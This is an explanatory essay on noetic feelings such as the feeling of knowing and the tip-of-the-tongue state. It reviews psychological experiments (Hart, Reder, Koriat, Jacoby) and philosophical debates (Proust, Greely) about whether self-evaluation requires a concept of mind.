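# Noetic feelings and procedural metacognition: evaluating one's own thinking without a concept of mind

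## Noetic feelings and the idea of self-evaluation without concepts

A woman trying to name the lead actor in a film she saw last year may be unable to recall the name but still feel sure that she knows it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing, which is the feeling that an answer one cannot now recall is in memory and could be recalled or recognized. The feeling leads her to keep searching her memory, go through the alphabet for the first letter, and tell a friend who is reaching for a phone to wait. If she had never heard of the actor, she would probably have said "no idea" at once instead of searching.

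The feeling of knowing is one of the noetic feelings, which arise during a cognitive task and bear on its success. Psychologists study them as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive activity, such as remembering, perceiving or reasoning. Philosophers took them up later, largely because of a proposal that Joëlle Proust, of the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, has defended most fully. She holds that a creature evaluates and guides its own thinking through these feelings, even if it has no concept of thinking.

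### What counts as a noetic feeling

Some writers call noetic feelings "epistemic feelings" or "metacognitive feelings". Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, require that such a feeling be conscious, that it be pleasant or unpleasant to some degree (that is, have valence), and that it concern the subject's own cognitive capacities and processes. A feeling can meet their requirement of consciousness by affecting what an experience is like, even if the person cannot report it. They list more than twenty candidates from the literature, without endorsing all of them, including confusion, déjà vu, surprise, the "aha" of sudden insight and the disorientation of being lost. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian (2014), in *Epistemic Feelings, Epistemic Emotions*, describe most noetic feelings as faint and fleeting, at the edge of attention.

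A noetic feeling differs from a judgment about one's own mind. Fernández Velasco and Loev give the example of contestants on the British quiz *University Challenge*, who often press the buzzer before the question is over and before any answer has come to mind, because they have a gut feeling that it will come. A contestant would be making a judgment if she reasoned, in explicit steps she could repeat to someone else, that the question was about opera, that she had never been good at opera and that she should leave it to a teammate.

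A feeling of knowing concerns whether something can be retrieved from memory, as Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian point out, and what is retrieved may be false, so the feeling does not require knowledge. For example, someone can feel certain of knowing the capital of Australia because they are about to recall "Sydney", which is wrong.

The tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person fails to retrieve a word but feels that retrieval is imminent, is closely related to the feeling of knowing. Researchers do not distinguish the two consistently. Many ask about the feeling of knowing only after recall has failed, which makes it hard to tell from a tip-of-the-tongue state. The psychologist Lynne Reder instead used "feeling of knowing" for a feeling that comes before any attempt at recall. The quiz contestant has the feeling in Reder's sense, and the woman who could not recall the actor has it in the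 more common sense.

### Before, during and after the task

Louise Goupil and Proust, in *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling* (2023), sorted noetic feelings by the stage of the task to which they belong. The entry on metacognition in OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, reproduces their classification, which comes to this:

| Stage | What the feeling bears on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
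| Before | Whether the goal matters and is within reach | Curiosity, familiarity, feeling of knowing, confidence about a coming attempt, tip-of-the-tongue state |
| During | How the work is going | Confusion, error, incomprehension, incoherence, interest or boredom |
| After | Whether the result is sound or interesting | Being right or wrong, having learned something, "eureka", confidence about an answer already given |

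Someone who reads an article about volcanoes may pass through all three stages in ten minutes. Curiosity leads her to start reading, confusion in the fourth paragraph prompts her to reread the third, and a feeling of understanding at the end lets her stop.

The stages are less distinct than they appear in the table. A tip-of-the-tongue state follows a failed attempt at recall, but it is in the first row because it concerns the next attempt. The feeling of error is in the middle row, but Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian illustrate it with someone who has finished a piece of mathematics and feels that it contains a slip. Whether that feeling comes during the task or after it depends on whether checking the answer is part of the task. It is therefore better to place a feeling by whether it concerns an outcome still to come or one already produced than by when it occurs.

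Curiosity is the most contested example of a noetic feeling. The philosopher Peter Carruthers explains it as a basic attitude of questioning that is directed at the world and involves no evaluation of one's own knowledge.

### Monitoring and control

The standard vocabulary for what these feelings do comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They divided cognition into two levels. The object-level is the remembering, perceiving or reasoning itself, and the meta-level contains a model of that activity. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, which updates the model as the activity goes on. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues, changes or stops the activity. Nelson and Narens compared the arrangement to a telephone handset, where monitoring is listening and control is speaking. The object-level has no model of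 the meta-level. Monitoring and control are also logically separate; for example, an instruction to keep searching contains no information about how the search is going.

In their account of memory search, a very quick, preliminary feeling of knowing settles whether to search at all. People can make a fairly accurate judgment of this sort in less time than they need to recall the answer. The search then runs automatically, though the person can add new cues, such as letters of the alphabet. After each failed attempt, the person in effect checks whether an answer is still worth more time, given the reward for finding it, and whether the feeling of knowing is still above the threshold for going on. The search ends when either check fails.

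In experiments that Nelson and Narens report, people who ended up giving no answer had searched longer when their feeling of knowing was stronger. When people gave a wrong answer, the strength of the feeling was unrelated to how long they took. This pattern fits the idea that the feeling governs when people give up. But it is a correlation, and something else, such as fragments of the answer coming to mind, could both strengthen the feeling and prolong the search.

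Control can use only the information that monitoring provides, and that information can be very inaccurate. In one study by Nelson and a colleague, college students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall it. On the test they recalled 49 percent of the items.

A person's confidence can be too high overall and still be higher for her right answers than for her wrong ones. Nelson and Narens measured how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones with a statistic called gamma. It uses every pair of questions of which a person got one right and one wrong, except pairs to which she gave equal confidence. If C is the number of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, and D the number in which the wrong one did, then gamma is (C − D) / (C + D). It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no relation,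 and students who are overconfident about everything could still score +1.

### Two roots of the word

The word "metacognition" is older than this framework and originally had a different meaning, knowledge about cognition. The child psychologist John Flavell coined "metamemory" and then "metacognition" in the 1970s, after Joseph Hart had shown experimentally in 1965 that feelings of knowing predict later recognition. Flavell modeled the terms on "metalanguage", the logicians' word for a language used to talk about another language. In a 1975 paper, he and Henry Wellman treated knowledge about cognition as a form of social cognition, consisting of generalizations about people that one also applies to oneself. Young children seemed to lack this knowledge. They claimed to know things they could not retrieve and expected to solve problems they then failed. Developmental psychologists came to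 date metacognition to the end of the preschool years, when children begin to attribute mental states to themselves and others.

The other root is the theory of control. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram analysed action as a loop they called test-operate-test-exit. The first test compares the present state with the goal. If they differ, an operation follows to reduce the difference, and the test is repeated. When there is no difference, the loop ends and control passes to the next one. In the case of the forgotten actor, the first test finds no name, the operation is to try the letter B, the next test finds a name that does not fit, and the loop continues until one does. This process can be described without referring to knowledge about minds.

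Nelson and Narens worked in the control tradition, but they took the terms "object-level" and "meta-level" from the logic and philosophy of mathematics, close to where Flavell had found his analogy. The borrowed terms hide a difference between a metalanguage, which has to refer to the sentences of the language it describes, and a controller, which may need only a signal that varies with how the process is going. A thermostat, for example, needs a temperature reading but not a concept of heat.

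The etymology of "metacognition" does not settle the disagreement between the two traditions. OECS glosses the Greek prefix "meta" as "about", but Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, reports a colleague's observation that in ancient Greek it meant "after", "over" or "between". She objects that defining metacognition as thought about thought makes a theory true by stipulation. She prefers to define it by function, as the abilities with which an individual monitors and controls its own cognitive activity. This definition leaves open whether those abilities always involve thinking about one's thoughts.

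### The opt-out task

Flavell's tradition relied heavily on what children said about themselves. Monkeys can't give such reports, so comparative psychologists devised the opt-out task, in which the subject may decline a trial. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which a correct response on the test earns a fairly large reward and declining earns a small but guaranteed one. Some versions also punish errors, for instance with a period in which the animal can earn nothing. The decline response is meant to be the equivalent of a person saying "I don't remember".

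The rewards and penalties determine how sure a subject should be before it takes the test. Let R be the reward for a correct response, L the loss for an error, S the sure reward for declining, and p the chance of being correct. Taking the test yields more on average than declining when pR − (1 − p)L is greater than S, that is, when p is greater than (S + L) / (R + L). A student in a multiple-choice exam who gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one and gets nothing for a blank should answer only if her chance of being right is better than one half. She has no way to look up that chance, so she goes by how confident she feels.

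Badly chosen rewards can spoil the experiment. In a well-known study, rats classified a noise as short or long for 6 food pellets if they were correct and none if they were wrong, or declined for a sure 3. The LessWrong post *metacognition in the rat* points out that answering therefore earns at least as much as declining, on average, whenever the rat's chance of being correct is at least 3/6, or one half. A rat can reach that threshold by guessing, so declining never earns it more. With 5 pellets for a correct response, the threshold would have been 60 percent, and declining the hardest noises would have earned more. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the rat maximizes its average number of pellets. A rat that prefers a sure thing might decline anyway, but then its rate of declining partly measures its attitude to risk.

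Researchers look for subjects to decline more often when the trial is hard or the memory is weak, and to be more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they could not decline. Crystal (2019) calls this difference in accuracy "accuracy divergence". The forced tests are essential because they show how accurate subjects are when they cannot skip the trials they would get wrong.

The classic memory version is the experiment in Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001), in which monkeys had to pick out a picture they had seen earlier. After a wait of 15 to 30 seconds, they nearly always took the test and did well. After two to four minutes, errors on the test were much more common, and one monkey always declined it while the other declined much more often than before. Such behaviour is hard to interpret. Computer simulations published in 2012 by the psychologist Mike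 Le Pelley reproduced the response patterns of several opt-out experiments using only learning from rewards. Newer designs clearly separate the primary task, which can be scored for accuracy, from the response by which the animal regulates it.

### Concepts, contents and the claim in dispute

We need three terms from philosophy to state what the two sides disagree about. A concept is an ability to think of something as a certain kind of thing, in any number of different thoughts. A child who has the concept of a lemon can recognize one, and can also think that lemons are sour or that there are none in the house. Likewise, someone who has the concept of memory can think that their memory for faces is poor and that their sister's is better.

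A mental state has nonconceptual content if a creature can be in that state without having the concepts used to describe what it represents. For example, a toddler can see which of two cups is nearer and reach for it without having the concept of distance that an adult would use to describe what the toddler sees.

A metarepresentation is a representation of a representation as a representation. Proust's example uses the belief "I solved this problem". A student who represents herself as having that belief is thinking about the belief and what it means, as well as about the problem, so she needs a concept of herself and some idea of what believing is.

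These terms let us distinguish the two kinds of metacognition. Conceptual metacognition is judging one's own cognition using concepts such as belief, memory or error. It draws on theories about oneself and the task, which may be wrong. For example, a girl who has heard that boys are better at mathematics may expect to fail a problem that she could solve. Procedural metacognition is monitoring and control guided by feelings or similar signals, without concepts of mental states. Adults make conceptual judgments and can use them to overrule a feeling, as when someone finds a page hard going but decides that it is worth the effort. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian, following Proust, describe the content of a noetic feeling as nonconceptual and not metarepresentational. They gloss it as "I can do this", but those are the theorist's words, as "distance" was in the toddler example.

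Researchers disagree about whether a noetic feeling can evaluate a creature's own cognition, and guide what the creature does next, without the creature having any concept of mind. If it can, a monkey or an infant can assess its own remembering without being able to think about memories. OECS calls those who accept this view, including Proust, dualists because they recognize procedural metacognition alongside the conceptual kind. Their opponents, the monists, including Carruthers and the psychologist Josef Perner, hold that uncertainty counts as metacognitive only when the subject represents it in a judgment about its own state of mind.

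## How a feeling of knowing arises: stored content or indirect cues

Most psychologists who study the feeling of knowing now think that it depends on cues, such as how familiar the question seems and how much comes to mind during the search. They think these cues usually, but not always, accompany knowing the answer. They reject the explanation that the woman who could not recall the actor's name would probably give, which is that she can sense the name in her memory. Proust relies on this work because a creature that uses such cues does not have to inspect its own memories.

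### Recall, judge, recognize

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reported the first two experiments on the question, with 22 and 16 participants. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe Hart's procedure, which dozens of later studies adopted. Participants first tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they could not answer, they predicted whether they would recognize the correct answer if they saw it. They then took a recognition test, and Hart compared their predictions with their results.

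Researchers use the recognition test because all failures look the same on a recall test. Someone who has momentarily forgotten the name "Jupiter" and someone who never learned the planets both leave a blank, but the first is much more likely to pick the name from a list.

Hart found that the predictions were fairly accurate. Later studies confirmed that when people cannot recall an answer, they are more likely to recognize it if their feeling of knowing is stronger, both for general knowledge and for material learned in the laboratory. Hart thought a process for monitoring memory would be useful because storage and retrieval can both fail.

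The simplest explanation of Hart's result is that the feeling comes from detecting the stored answer. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics to Feelings of Knowing*, attribute this theory to Hart. They call it "trace access", after the trace that learning leaves in memory, and others call it "direct access". The philosopher Nathaniel Greely (2021), in *Epistemic feelings, metacognition, and the Lima problem*, disagrees with the attribution because he finds Hart's remarks about a memory monitor too brief and general to commit him to direct access.

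The philosopher Jérôme Dokic raised a difficulty for the theory. Suppose I feel that I know the capital of Peru but cannot recall the name "Lima". If I had the feeling because I perceived the memory, I should be able to report what I perceived. It is hard to see how I could perceive that an answer is there without perceiving which answer it is.

A person who cannot recall an answer might still have direct access to the stored memory, in at least two ways. Greely (2023), in *Nonconceptual Metacognition*, points out that perception is often partial. In dim light one can see an object's shape but not its colour, and one might likewise have access to only part of a memory. He also mentions a possibility from Nelson, Gerler and Narens, that the feeling of knowing reflects only how strongly the question is associated with the answer. If the association is strong enough, the person recalls the answer.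 If it is somewhat weaker, she cannot recall the answer but feels that she knows it, and if it is weaker still, she does neither. The strength of an association carries no information about what the answer is, so a person could be sensitive to it and still be unable to give the answer. The case against direct access therefore has to come from experiments.

Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people have information about their own memories that an observer lacks. 106 people tried to answer general-knowledge questions, predicted which of the unanswered ones they would be most likely to recognize, and took a multiple-choice test. An observer who had watched each person try to recall the answers made predictions about the same items. People predicted their own results more accurately than the observers did. Direct access to stored content would explain this, but so would indirect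 cues, since only the person answering could tell how familiar a question seemed and what partial information came to mind during the search.

### The familiarity of the question

According to the cue-familiarity theory, which Lynne Reder proposed in 1987, the more familiar a question seems, the stronger the quick feeling of knowing it produces. To test this, Reder tried to make some questions more familiar without making their answers easier to find. She had participants judge how common various words were, then used some of those words in general-knowledge questions. Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that participants had stronger initial feelings of knowing for those questions, with no matching improvement in recalling or recognizing the answers.

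Bennett Schwartz and Janet Metcalfe repeated the result in 1992 with feelings that people reported after recall had failed. They also showed people the answers in advance, which generally did not strengthen the feeling. If the direct-access theory were right, the feeling should have grown stronger, since seeing the answer ought to strengthen the memory that the feeling supposedly detects.

In a 1992 experiment, Reder and Frank Ritter had participants practise arithmetic problems that are hard to do in one's head, such as 23 × 27. Participants then saw a series of problems and chose for each whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it. Retrieval earned more points but had to be done in less than a second, compared with about fifteen seconds for calculation. Reder and Ritter treated the choice to retrieve as a sign of a feeling of knowing.

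Some of the problems were new combinations of familiar numbers. For example, a participant who had practised 23 × 27 and 16 × 27 might see 23 × 16. She had no stored answer to retrieve, but the more often participants had seen the parts of a problem, the more often they chose retrieval. Exposure to the parts predicted their choices better than success in producing the answer did. Practice on 25 + 39 even made people more likely to claim that they knew 25 × 39. In a later study, Reder and other colleagues found that familiarity with a problem strengthened the feeling of knowing even when participants did not have enough time to find the answer, so they probably did not find the answer first and then feel that they knew it.

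In Metcalfe, Schwartz and Scott Joaquim (1993), participants learned two lists of word pairs and then tried to recall the second word of a pair when they saw the first. Some first words appeared in both lists with different partners, such as "candle–river" in the first list and "candle–bishop" in the second. Participants who failed to recall the partner had a stronger feeling of knowing when the first word had appeared in both lists. Repeating the partner instead of the first word did not strengthen the feeling. Two partners for the same word normally interfere with each other in memory, so if the feeling came from detecting the stored partner, repeating the first word should have weakened it or left it unchanged.

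This result is less decisive than it seems. Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that in one of the experiments, repeating the first word also led participants to produce more answers, both right and wrong. The repeated word may have strengthened the feeling by bringing more to mind, not just by being familiar. Greely adds that the expected interference did not appear on the recognition test, so the feeling followed recognition nearly as well as it followed repetition. Reder's experiment with word judgments is better evidence because exposure to a few words from a question gives people no candidate answers.

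Familiarity also affects how quickly people decide that they do not know something. When experimenters made unanswerable questions more familiar, participants took longer to respond "don't know" and more often claimed, wrongly, to know the answer.

### What comes to mind during the search

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, proposed a different cue. When people fail to recall an answer, something still tends to come to mind, such as a first letter, a similar name or the place where they heard it. According to his accessibility theory, the feeling of knowing grows stronger as more of this partial information comes to mind and as it comes more easily. People cannot directly check whether the information belongs to the right answer, so wrong information strengthens the feeling too.

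Koriat tested the theory in 1993 with four-letter strings that did not form words. Participants studied a string, then recalled as many of its letters as they could and rated how likely they were to recognize the whole string among similar ones. Their ratings rose with the number of letters they produced, both correct and incorrect. Among attempts that produced the same number of letters, ratings were higher when the first letter came sooner.

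The ratings were still fairly accurate. In one experiment, the average gamma between a participant's ratings and her later recognition was .55. The gamma between the number of letters she had recalled, right or wrong, and her later recognition was .58. An experimenter who counted the letters could therefore predict recognition about as well as the participant could. Any further access she may have had to the stored string did not make her predictions more accurate than the count.

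A feeling of knowing can be accurate even though wrong information strengthens it as much as right information, because what comes to mind is usually right. The invented trials below illustrate this with a participant whose feeling is proportional in strength to the number of letters she recalls.

| String studied | Letters recalled | Right | Wrong | Strength of feeling | Recognized later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
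| FKDR | F, K, D | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| BTLM | B, T, S | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| GPNC | G, P | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| HWZJ | X, V, R | 0 | 3 | 3 | No |
| QSVD | L | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| RXFB | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Pairing each of the three strings she recognized with each of the three she did not gives nine pairs. The recognized string had the stronger feeling in six pairs and the weaker feeling in one, and the other two were ties. Gamma is therefore (6 − 1) / (6 + 1), or about .71. She never checked which letters were right. The feeling still predicted recognition well because seven of the twelve letters she recalled were right and she tended to recall more letters of the strings she had learned. The exception was HWZJ, for which the feeling was as strong as for FKDR although every letter she recalled was wrong.

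The theory predicts that the feeling will be unreliable when most of what comes to mind is wrong. Koriat (1995) confirmed this with general-knowledge questions, which he classified by how many people offered an answer and how many of those answers were correct. People who could not answer a question had a stronger feeling of knowing if other people tended to answer it, whether or not they later recognized the correct answer. A stronger feeling went with better recognition for questions that drew mostly correct answers, but this relation disappeared or reversed for questions that drew mostly wrong ones. "What is the capital of Australia?" is a question of the second kind, because many people think of Sydney.

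In one question, Koriat asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in. None gave the correct answer, Connecticut, but 42 percent gave a wrong one, naming at least nine states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognizing the right state at 45 percent on average, but only 8 percent of them recognized it. If they had been detecting a stored answer, they should have felt that they did not know.

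### How the two cues combine

Koriat asked another group where the College of William and Mary is. Nobody offered an answer, and people felt, correctly, that they did not know. The possible answers were the same fifty states as for Yale, so the difference must have come from the name of the college. Koriat and Levy-Sadot concluded that familiarity and accessibility work in sequence. A familiar name in the question produces an early feeling of knowing, which prompts a search of memory, and whatever the search brings to mind strengthens the feeling. If the name is unfamiliar, the person hardly searches, so the number of possible answers she could have thought of makes little difference.

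They tested this with sets of four questions. In one set, the questions were who composed the music for *Swan Lake*, who choreographed it, and who did each for a much less familiar ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. This varied the familiarity of the ballet separately from the number of candidate answers that might come to mind. Other students, given 40 seconds to list members of each category, came up with about seven for large categories, such as composers, and two for small ones, such as choreographers.

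Forty students tried to answer the questions and rated their chance of picking the right answer from four alternatives. The average rating was 49 percent when the name in the question was familiar and 33 percent when it was not. The average was 45 percent for large categories and 38 percent for small ones, and most of this difference came from questions with familiar names. Someone reasoning carefully might instead be less confident when there are more composers to choose between.

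The evidence on timing is weaker. In another experiment, students decided whether each question should count towards their score on a later two-alternative test. The scoring matched the multiple-choice exam in the opt-out example, so accepting a question raised the expected score only if the chance of being right was above one half. Some students decided as soon as they had read the question and others after ten seconds. Koriat and Levy-Sadot expected the quick decisions to depend mainly on familiarity, but category size clearly affected them too. Category size had a larger effect for familiar names in the delayed group, as before, but not in the immediate group. However, this difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

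The quick decisions took 2.2 seconds on average, including reading, which may have been too slow to isolate the early feeling. Arango-Muñoz (2014), in *The nature of epistemic feelings*, cites an estimate by Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber that this feeling arises within 300 to 500 milliseconds, well before a memory can be retrieved. Students who took two seconds could have begun to search their memory. So there is good evidence that both cues matter and interact, but less evidence that they come in the order Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed.

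### Words on the tip of the tongue

The tip-of-the-tongue state seems to be the best case for direct access because people in this state know so much about the missing word. In 1966 Roger Brown and David McNeill read participants definitions of rare words and asked them for the words. Those who felt they were about to find a word could give its first letter, its number of syllables and words that sounded like it more accurately than chance. For example, people looking for "sextant" came up with "secant" and "sextet". They could not have worked out those sounds from the definition of a navigational instrument, so they must have had access to part of the word.

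The psychologists Deborah Burke and Donald MacKay attribute the tip-of-the-tongue state to weak links between a word's meaning and its sound. In their model, memory stores the two separately. A definition activates the meaning, and activation normally spreads to the sound. When the link is weak, too little activation spreads, so the person recalls the meaning and perhaps a few sounds but not the word. Links weaken with age and when a person rarely uses a word or has not used it recently.

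The model fits what researchers know about who has these states. They become more common with age. Bilingual people report more of them than monolingual people for ordinary words, but not for proper names. Bilingual people use the words of each language less often, but many names are the same in both.

But a weak link explains only why the word does not come, not why the person feels that it is about to come. Many failures of recall involve no such feeling, and Schwartz argued that the processes that produce the feeling are not always the ones that retrieve the word. In a 1998 study, he mixed questions that have no answer with ordinary ones. "What is the name of Mercury's moon?" would be such a question, since Mercury has no moon. People sometimes reported tip-of-the-tongue states for these questions, although there was no correct word to detect.

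The feeling may have come from a real word that was partly active, such as the name of another planet's moon, as a defender of direct access could argue. That would still fit Koriat's theory, which predicts that something merely resembling an answer can produce the feeling. Koriat and Israel Lieblich had earlier found that definitions tend to produce strong feelings of knowing when they contain redundant details or when many other words roughly fit them. Both features bring more to mind without making the right word easier to recall.

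Schwartz also found a limit to the accessibility theory. He and Steven Smith taught people about imaginary animals and then asked them for the names. People who had seen pictures of the animals reported more tip-of-the-tongue states, but those who had learned the animals' diet and size did not. So the amount of information alone does not determine the feeling.

William James thought that the gap left by a missing name was surprisingly definite, because we reject wrong names at once when someone suggests them. But we can do this without comparing them with the right name. Someone trying to recall the word "sextant" from its definition can reject "sextet" because she knows that a sextet is a group of six musicians, which doesn't fit the definition.

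The two kinds of theory therefore explain different aspects of this state. Weak links explain why the word is missing and how parts of it can still come to mind, and cues explain why the person expects to find it, including when she is mistaken.

### Greely's case against a separate mechanism

Greely thinks the experiments do not rule out direct access. He argues against a view he calls evaluativism, which he attributes to Proust, Dokic, Koriat and Santiago Arango-Muñoz. On this view, noetic feelings come from a distinct and primitive mechanism that has no access to the memory the feeling is about and uses only cues that tend to go with having that memory.

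Greely first objects that researchers have confused access with accuracy. Suppose I have wrongly learned that Quito is the capital of Peru. When asked for the capital, I may feel that I know it and then answer "Quito". An experimenter would count this as a failure of the feeling to track my memory, but I did have access to my memory, which was mistaken. Similarly, Koriat's participants may have had access to letters they had stored wrongly. Reder and Ritter's participants may have chosen retrieval for 23 × 16 because they had misremembered a problem they had practised.

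His other objection is that the supposed cues are parts of the answer. If I am trying to recall the capital of Peru and "Lim" comes to mind, I have three of the name's four letters, and it would be strange to call this an indirect cue and deny that I have access to the memory. Greely extends the point to related facts and to the question itself. On many theories of meaning, being the capital of Peru is part of what "Lima" means to someone who knows the city. To separate the answer sharply from related information, evaluativists would have to defend a theory on which a word's meaning does not depend on its connections to other words and beliefs.

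Greely is right that a feeling of knowing may track what is stored in memory even when it does not track the truth. But his explanation requires participants to have stored a wrong answer, which is hard to believe for some of the experiments. For example, when Reder's participants judged how common a word was, they learned no answer, right or wrong, to the question in which the word later appeared.

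In the experiment with composers and choreographers, people might have felt they knew more answers in some conditions because they really did know more. To test this, Koriat and Levy-Sadot looked separately at eight sets of questions to which no participant had recalled a correct answer. Familiar names and large categories still strengthened the feeling of knowing, even when the researchers excluded the few trials on which a participant had written down a wrong answer.

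Greely suggests that people asked about a ballet are likely to know some composer, and that this may be enough to produce the feeling of knowing. But someone can know of Tchaikovsky without having stored the answer to who composed *The Legend of Joseph*. If a name that merely fits the category can strengthen the feeling, the feeling depends on what the question brings to mind, which is what the accessibility theory claims.

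The feeling of knowing grows stronger when experimenters make only the question more familiar, but generally not when they expose people only to the answer. This causal difference holds whether or not the question counts as part of the meaning of an answer such as "Lima". It is strong evidence against the theory that the feeling simply detects the stored answer, but it does not rule out some contribution from access to the answer.

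More recent experiments have not settled how much access contributes. In 2013 Maciej Hanczakowski and colleagues found that familiar cues raised feelings of knowing regardless of how well people actually performed. As Greely notes, they had no independent measure of access, so the familiar cues might have brought the answer, or something mistaken for it, closer to mind. Other researchers have asked which partial information matters. Christopher Hertzog and colleagues, whom Greely cites, found in 2014 that the feeling also depends on what people remember about how they learned the material. For example, someone who learned the name "Baker" by picturing a loaf of bread may later recall only the loaf and still feel that she knows the name. Ayanna Thomas and colleagues had found in 2012 that feelings of knowing were more accurate when people had attended to a cue's meaning while learning, rather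 than to something superficial like the colour of the type. People acquire such cues while learning the answer, so the cues are connected to the answer without being the answer itself.

This answers only part of Greely's criticism. A loaf of bread, a recalled letter and a composer's name are all contents, that is, things that come to mind. Proust (2016), in *How does metacognition work?*, goes beyond the claim that the feeling depends on cues. She holds that the brain predicts success from features of the vehicle, the physical or computational process that carries a content, without needing to inspect the content. Koriat's finding about the number of letters does not support this, because it concerns how much came to mind. His finding about speed supports it better. With the number of letters held constant, people felt surer when the letters came sooner, and that speed is a feature of the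 process of remembering rather than of the letters.

Greely thinks that noetic feelings may well be a nonconceptual form of metacognition, but that they need no separate mechanism and may work by direct access to memory. A monkey's feeling about its memory could then be nonconceptual even if Proust were wrong about what causes it.

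## Ease of processing as a cue and how it misleads

How quickly letters came to mind for Koriat's participants is an example of fluency, the ease or speed with which someone perceives, retrieves or understands something. People rely on fluency for many judgments besides feelings of knowing, such as whether a name is famous, whether a statement is true or whether a puzzle will be hard for others. These judgments can go wrong when something unrelated to the question has made the processing easy.

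### Three kinds of fluency

Perceptual fluency is how easily we perceive something. For example, dark print on a white page is easier to read than pale print. Retrieval fluency is how easily something comes to mind from memory, as in Koriat's experiment. Conceptual fluency is how easily we understand something. In an example from the psychologist Bruce Whittlesea, "boat" is easy to understand after "The stormy seas tossed the" because readers already expect a word with that meaning.

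A single event can increase more than one kind of fluency. Someone who reads a sentence for the second time recognizes the words faster and grasps the meaning faster. But different kinds of fluency can affect judgments differently. In 1993 Whittlesea asked people whether a word was related in meaning to words on an earlier list. A sentence that led them to expect the word affected their answers, but making the word easier to see did not.

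### When ease predicts success

Ease of processing is a good cue to the extent that it has gone along with being right in the past. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) uses this idea to explain why people believe statements that are easy to process. They often can't check a statement against the facts, but they can tell how easy it is to process, and they have learned that easy statements are more often true. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) place this explanation in the tradition of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied how people use cues they can observe to judge things they can't.

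There is reason to expect ease of processing to correlate with truth, because people mostly say what they believe, and a question like this one, "What is the capital of Australia?", has one true answer but many possible false ones. Someone will therefore hear that the capital is Canberra more often than any particular false alternative, and the repetition makes the true statement easier to process.

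How well ease indicates truth depends on how often true and false statements each feel easy. Suppose that half the statements a woman meets are true, and that 60 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false ones feel easy to her. An easy statement is then twice as likely to be true as false, so its chance of being true is two thirds. If true and false statements felt easy equally often, she could not use ease to tell them apart. If the two percentages were reversed, an easy statement would have only a one-third chance of being true, and she should trust it less than a difficult one.

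Even if ease of processing is usually a reliable cue, it fails when it has an unusual cause. Psychologists call it misattribution when someone mistakes the cause of the ease.

### Becoming famous overnight

The best-known demonstration of misattribution comes from *Becoming Famous Overnight* (Jacoby, Brown and colleagues, 1989). Students read aloud a list of nonfamous names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. They later judged whether each name in a second list was famous. The second list included names from the first, new nonfamous names, and names of moderately famous people, such as the architect Christopher Wren.

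Just before the test, the experimenters reminded the students that nobody on the first list was famous. A student who remembered reading a name there could therefore be certain it was not famous. If reading a name made students more likely to call it famous, conscious memory of the list could not be the cause, because it would have made them less likely to do so.

Twelve students took the test at once and another twelve took it a day later. They called the following percentages of names famous:

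| Time of test | New nonfamous names | Nonfamous names read once | Nonfamous names read four times | Famous names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 21 | 12 | 3 | 64 |
| After 24 hours | 8 | 16 | 8 | 55 |

On the immediate test, students were less likely to call a name famous if they had read it on the list than if it was new. A day later, having read a name once made them twice as likely to call it famous. Jacoby and colleagues concluded that the names still seemed familiar after students had forgotten where they had read them.

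The groups were small, and the percentage of names read once that students called famous rose only from 12 to 16. Much of the change came from new names, for which the percentage fell from 21 to 8. Jacoby and colleagues attribute this fall to greater caution, since students tested after a day were also less willing to call famous names famous. But caution alone would not explain why these students judged names they had read to be famous more often than new names.

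In a second experiment, students read a longer list and took the test straight afterwards. Those who judged only fame called 38 percent of the old nonfamous names famous and 32 percent of the new ones. For those who also had to say, after each fame judgment, whether the name had been on the list, the figures were 20 and 23 percent. The students could apparently have avoided the mistake by thinking about where they had seen a name, but many did not do so until someone asked them.

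Inattention can have an effect similar to a day's delay. In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) had people read names while their attention was divided. They were later much worse at recognizing the names, but they were still more likely to judge a name famous if they had read it.

### Repetition, legibility and truth

People also tend to believe a statement more if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. In the original 1977 study, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked people to rate the truth of trivia statements on three occasions two weeks apart. Participants came to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 366 estimates of the effect from 182 studies with 31,184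 participants. An earlier meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues found an average effect of about half a standard deviation.

Repeating a statement makes it easier to process, but a person may also remember having read it and take that as evidence that it is true. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz varied the colour of the print to isolate the effect of ease of processing. People were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when it stood out clearly from the background, an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations. Some later studies found much larger effects.

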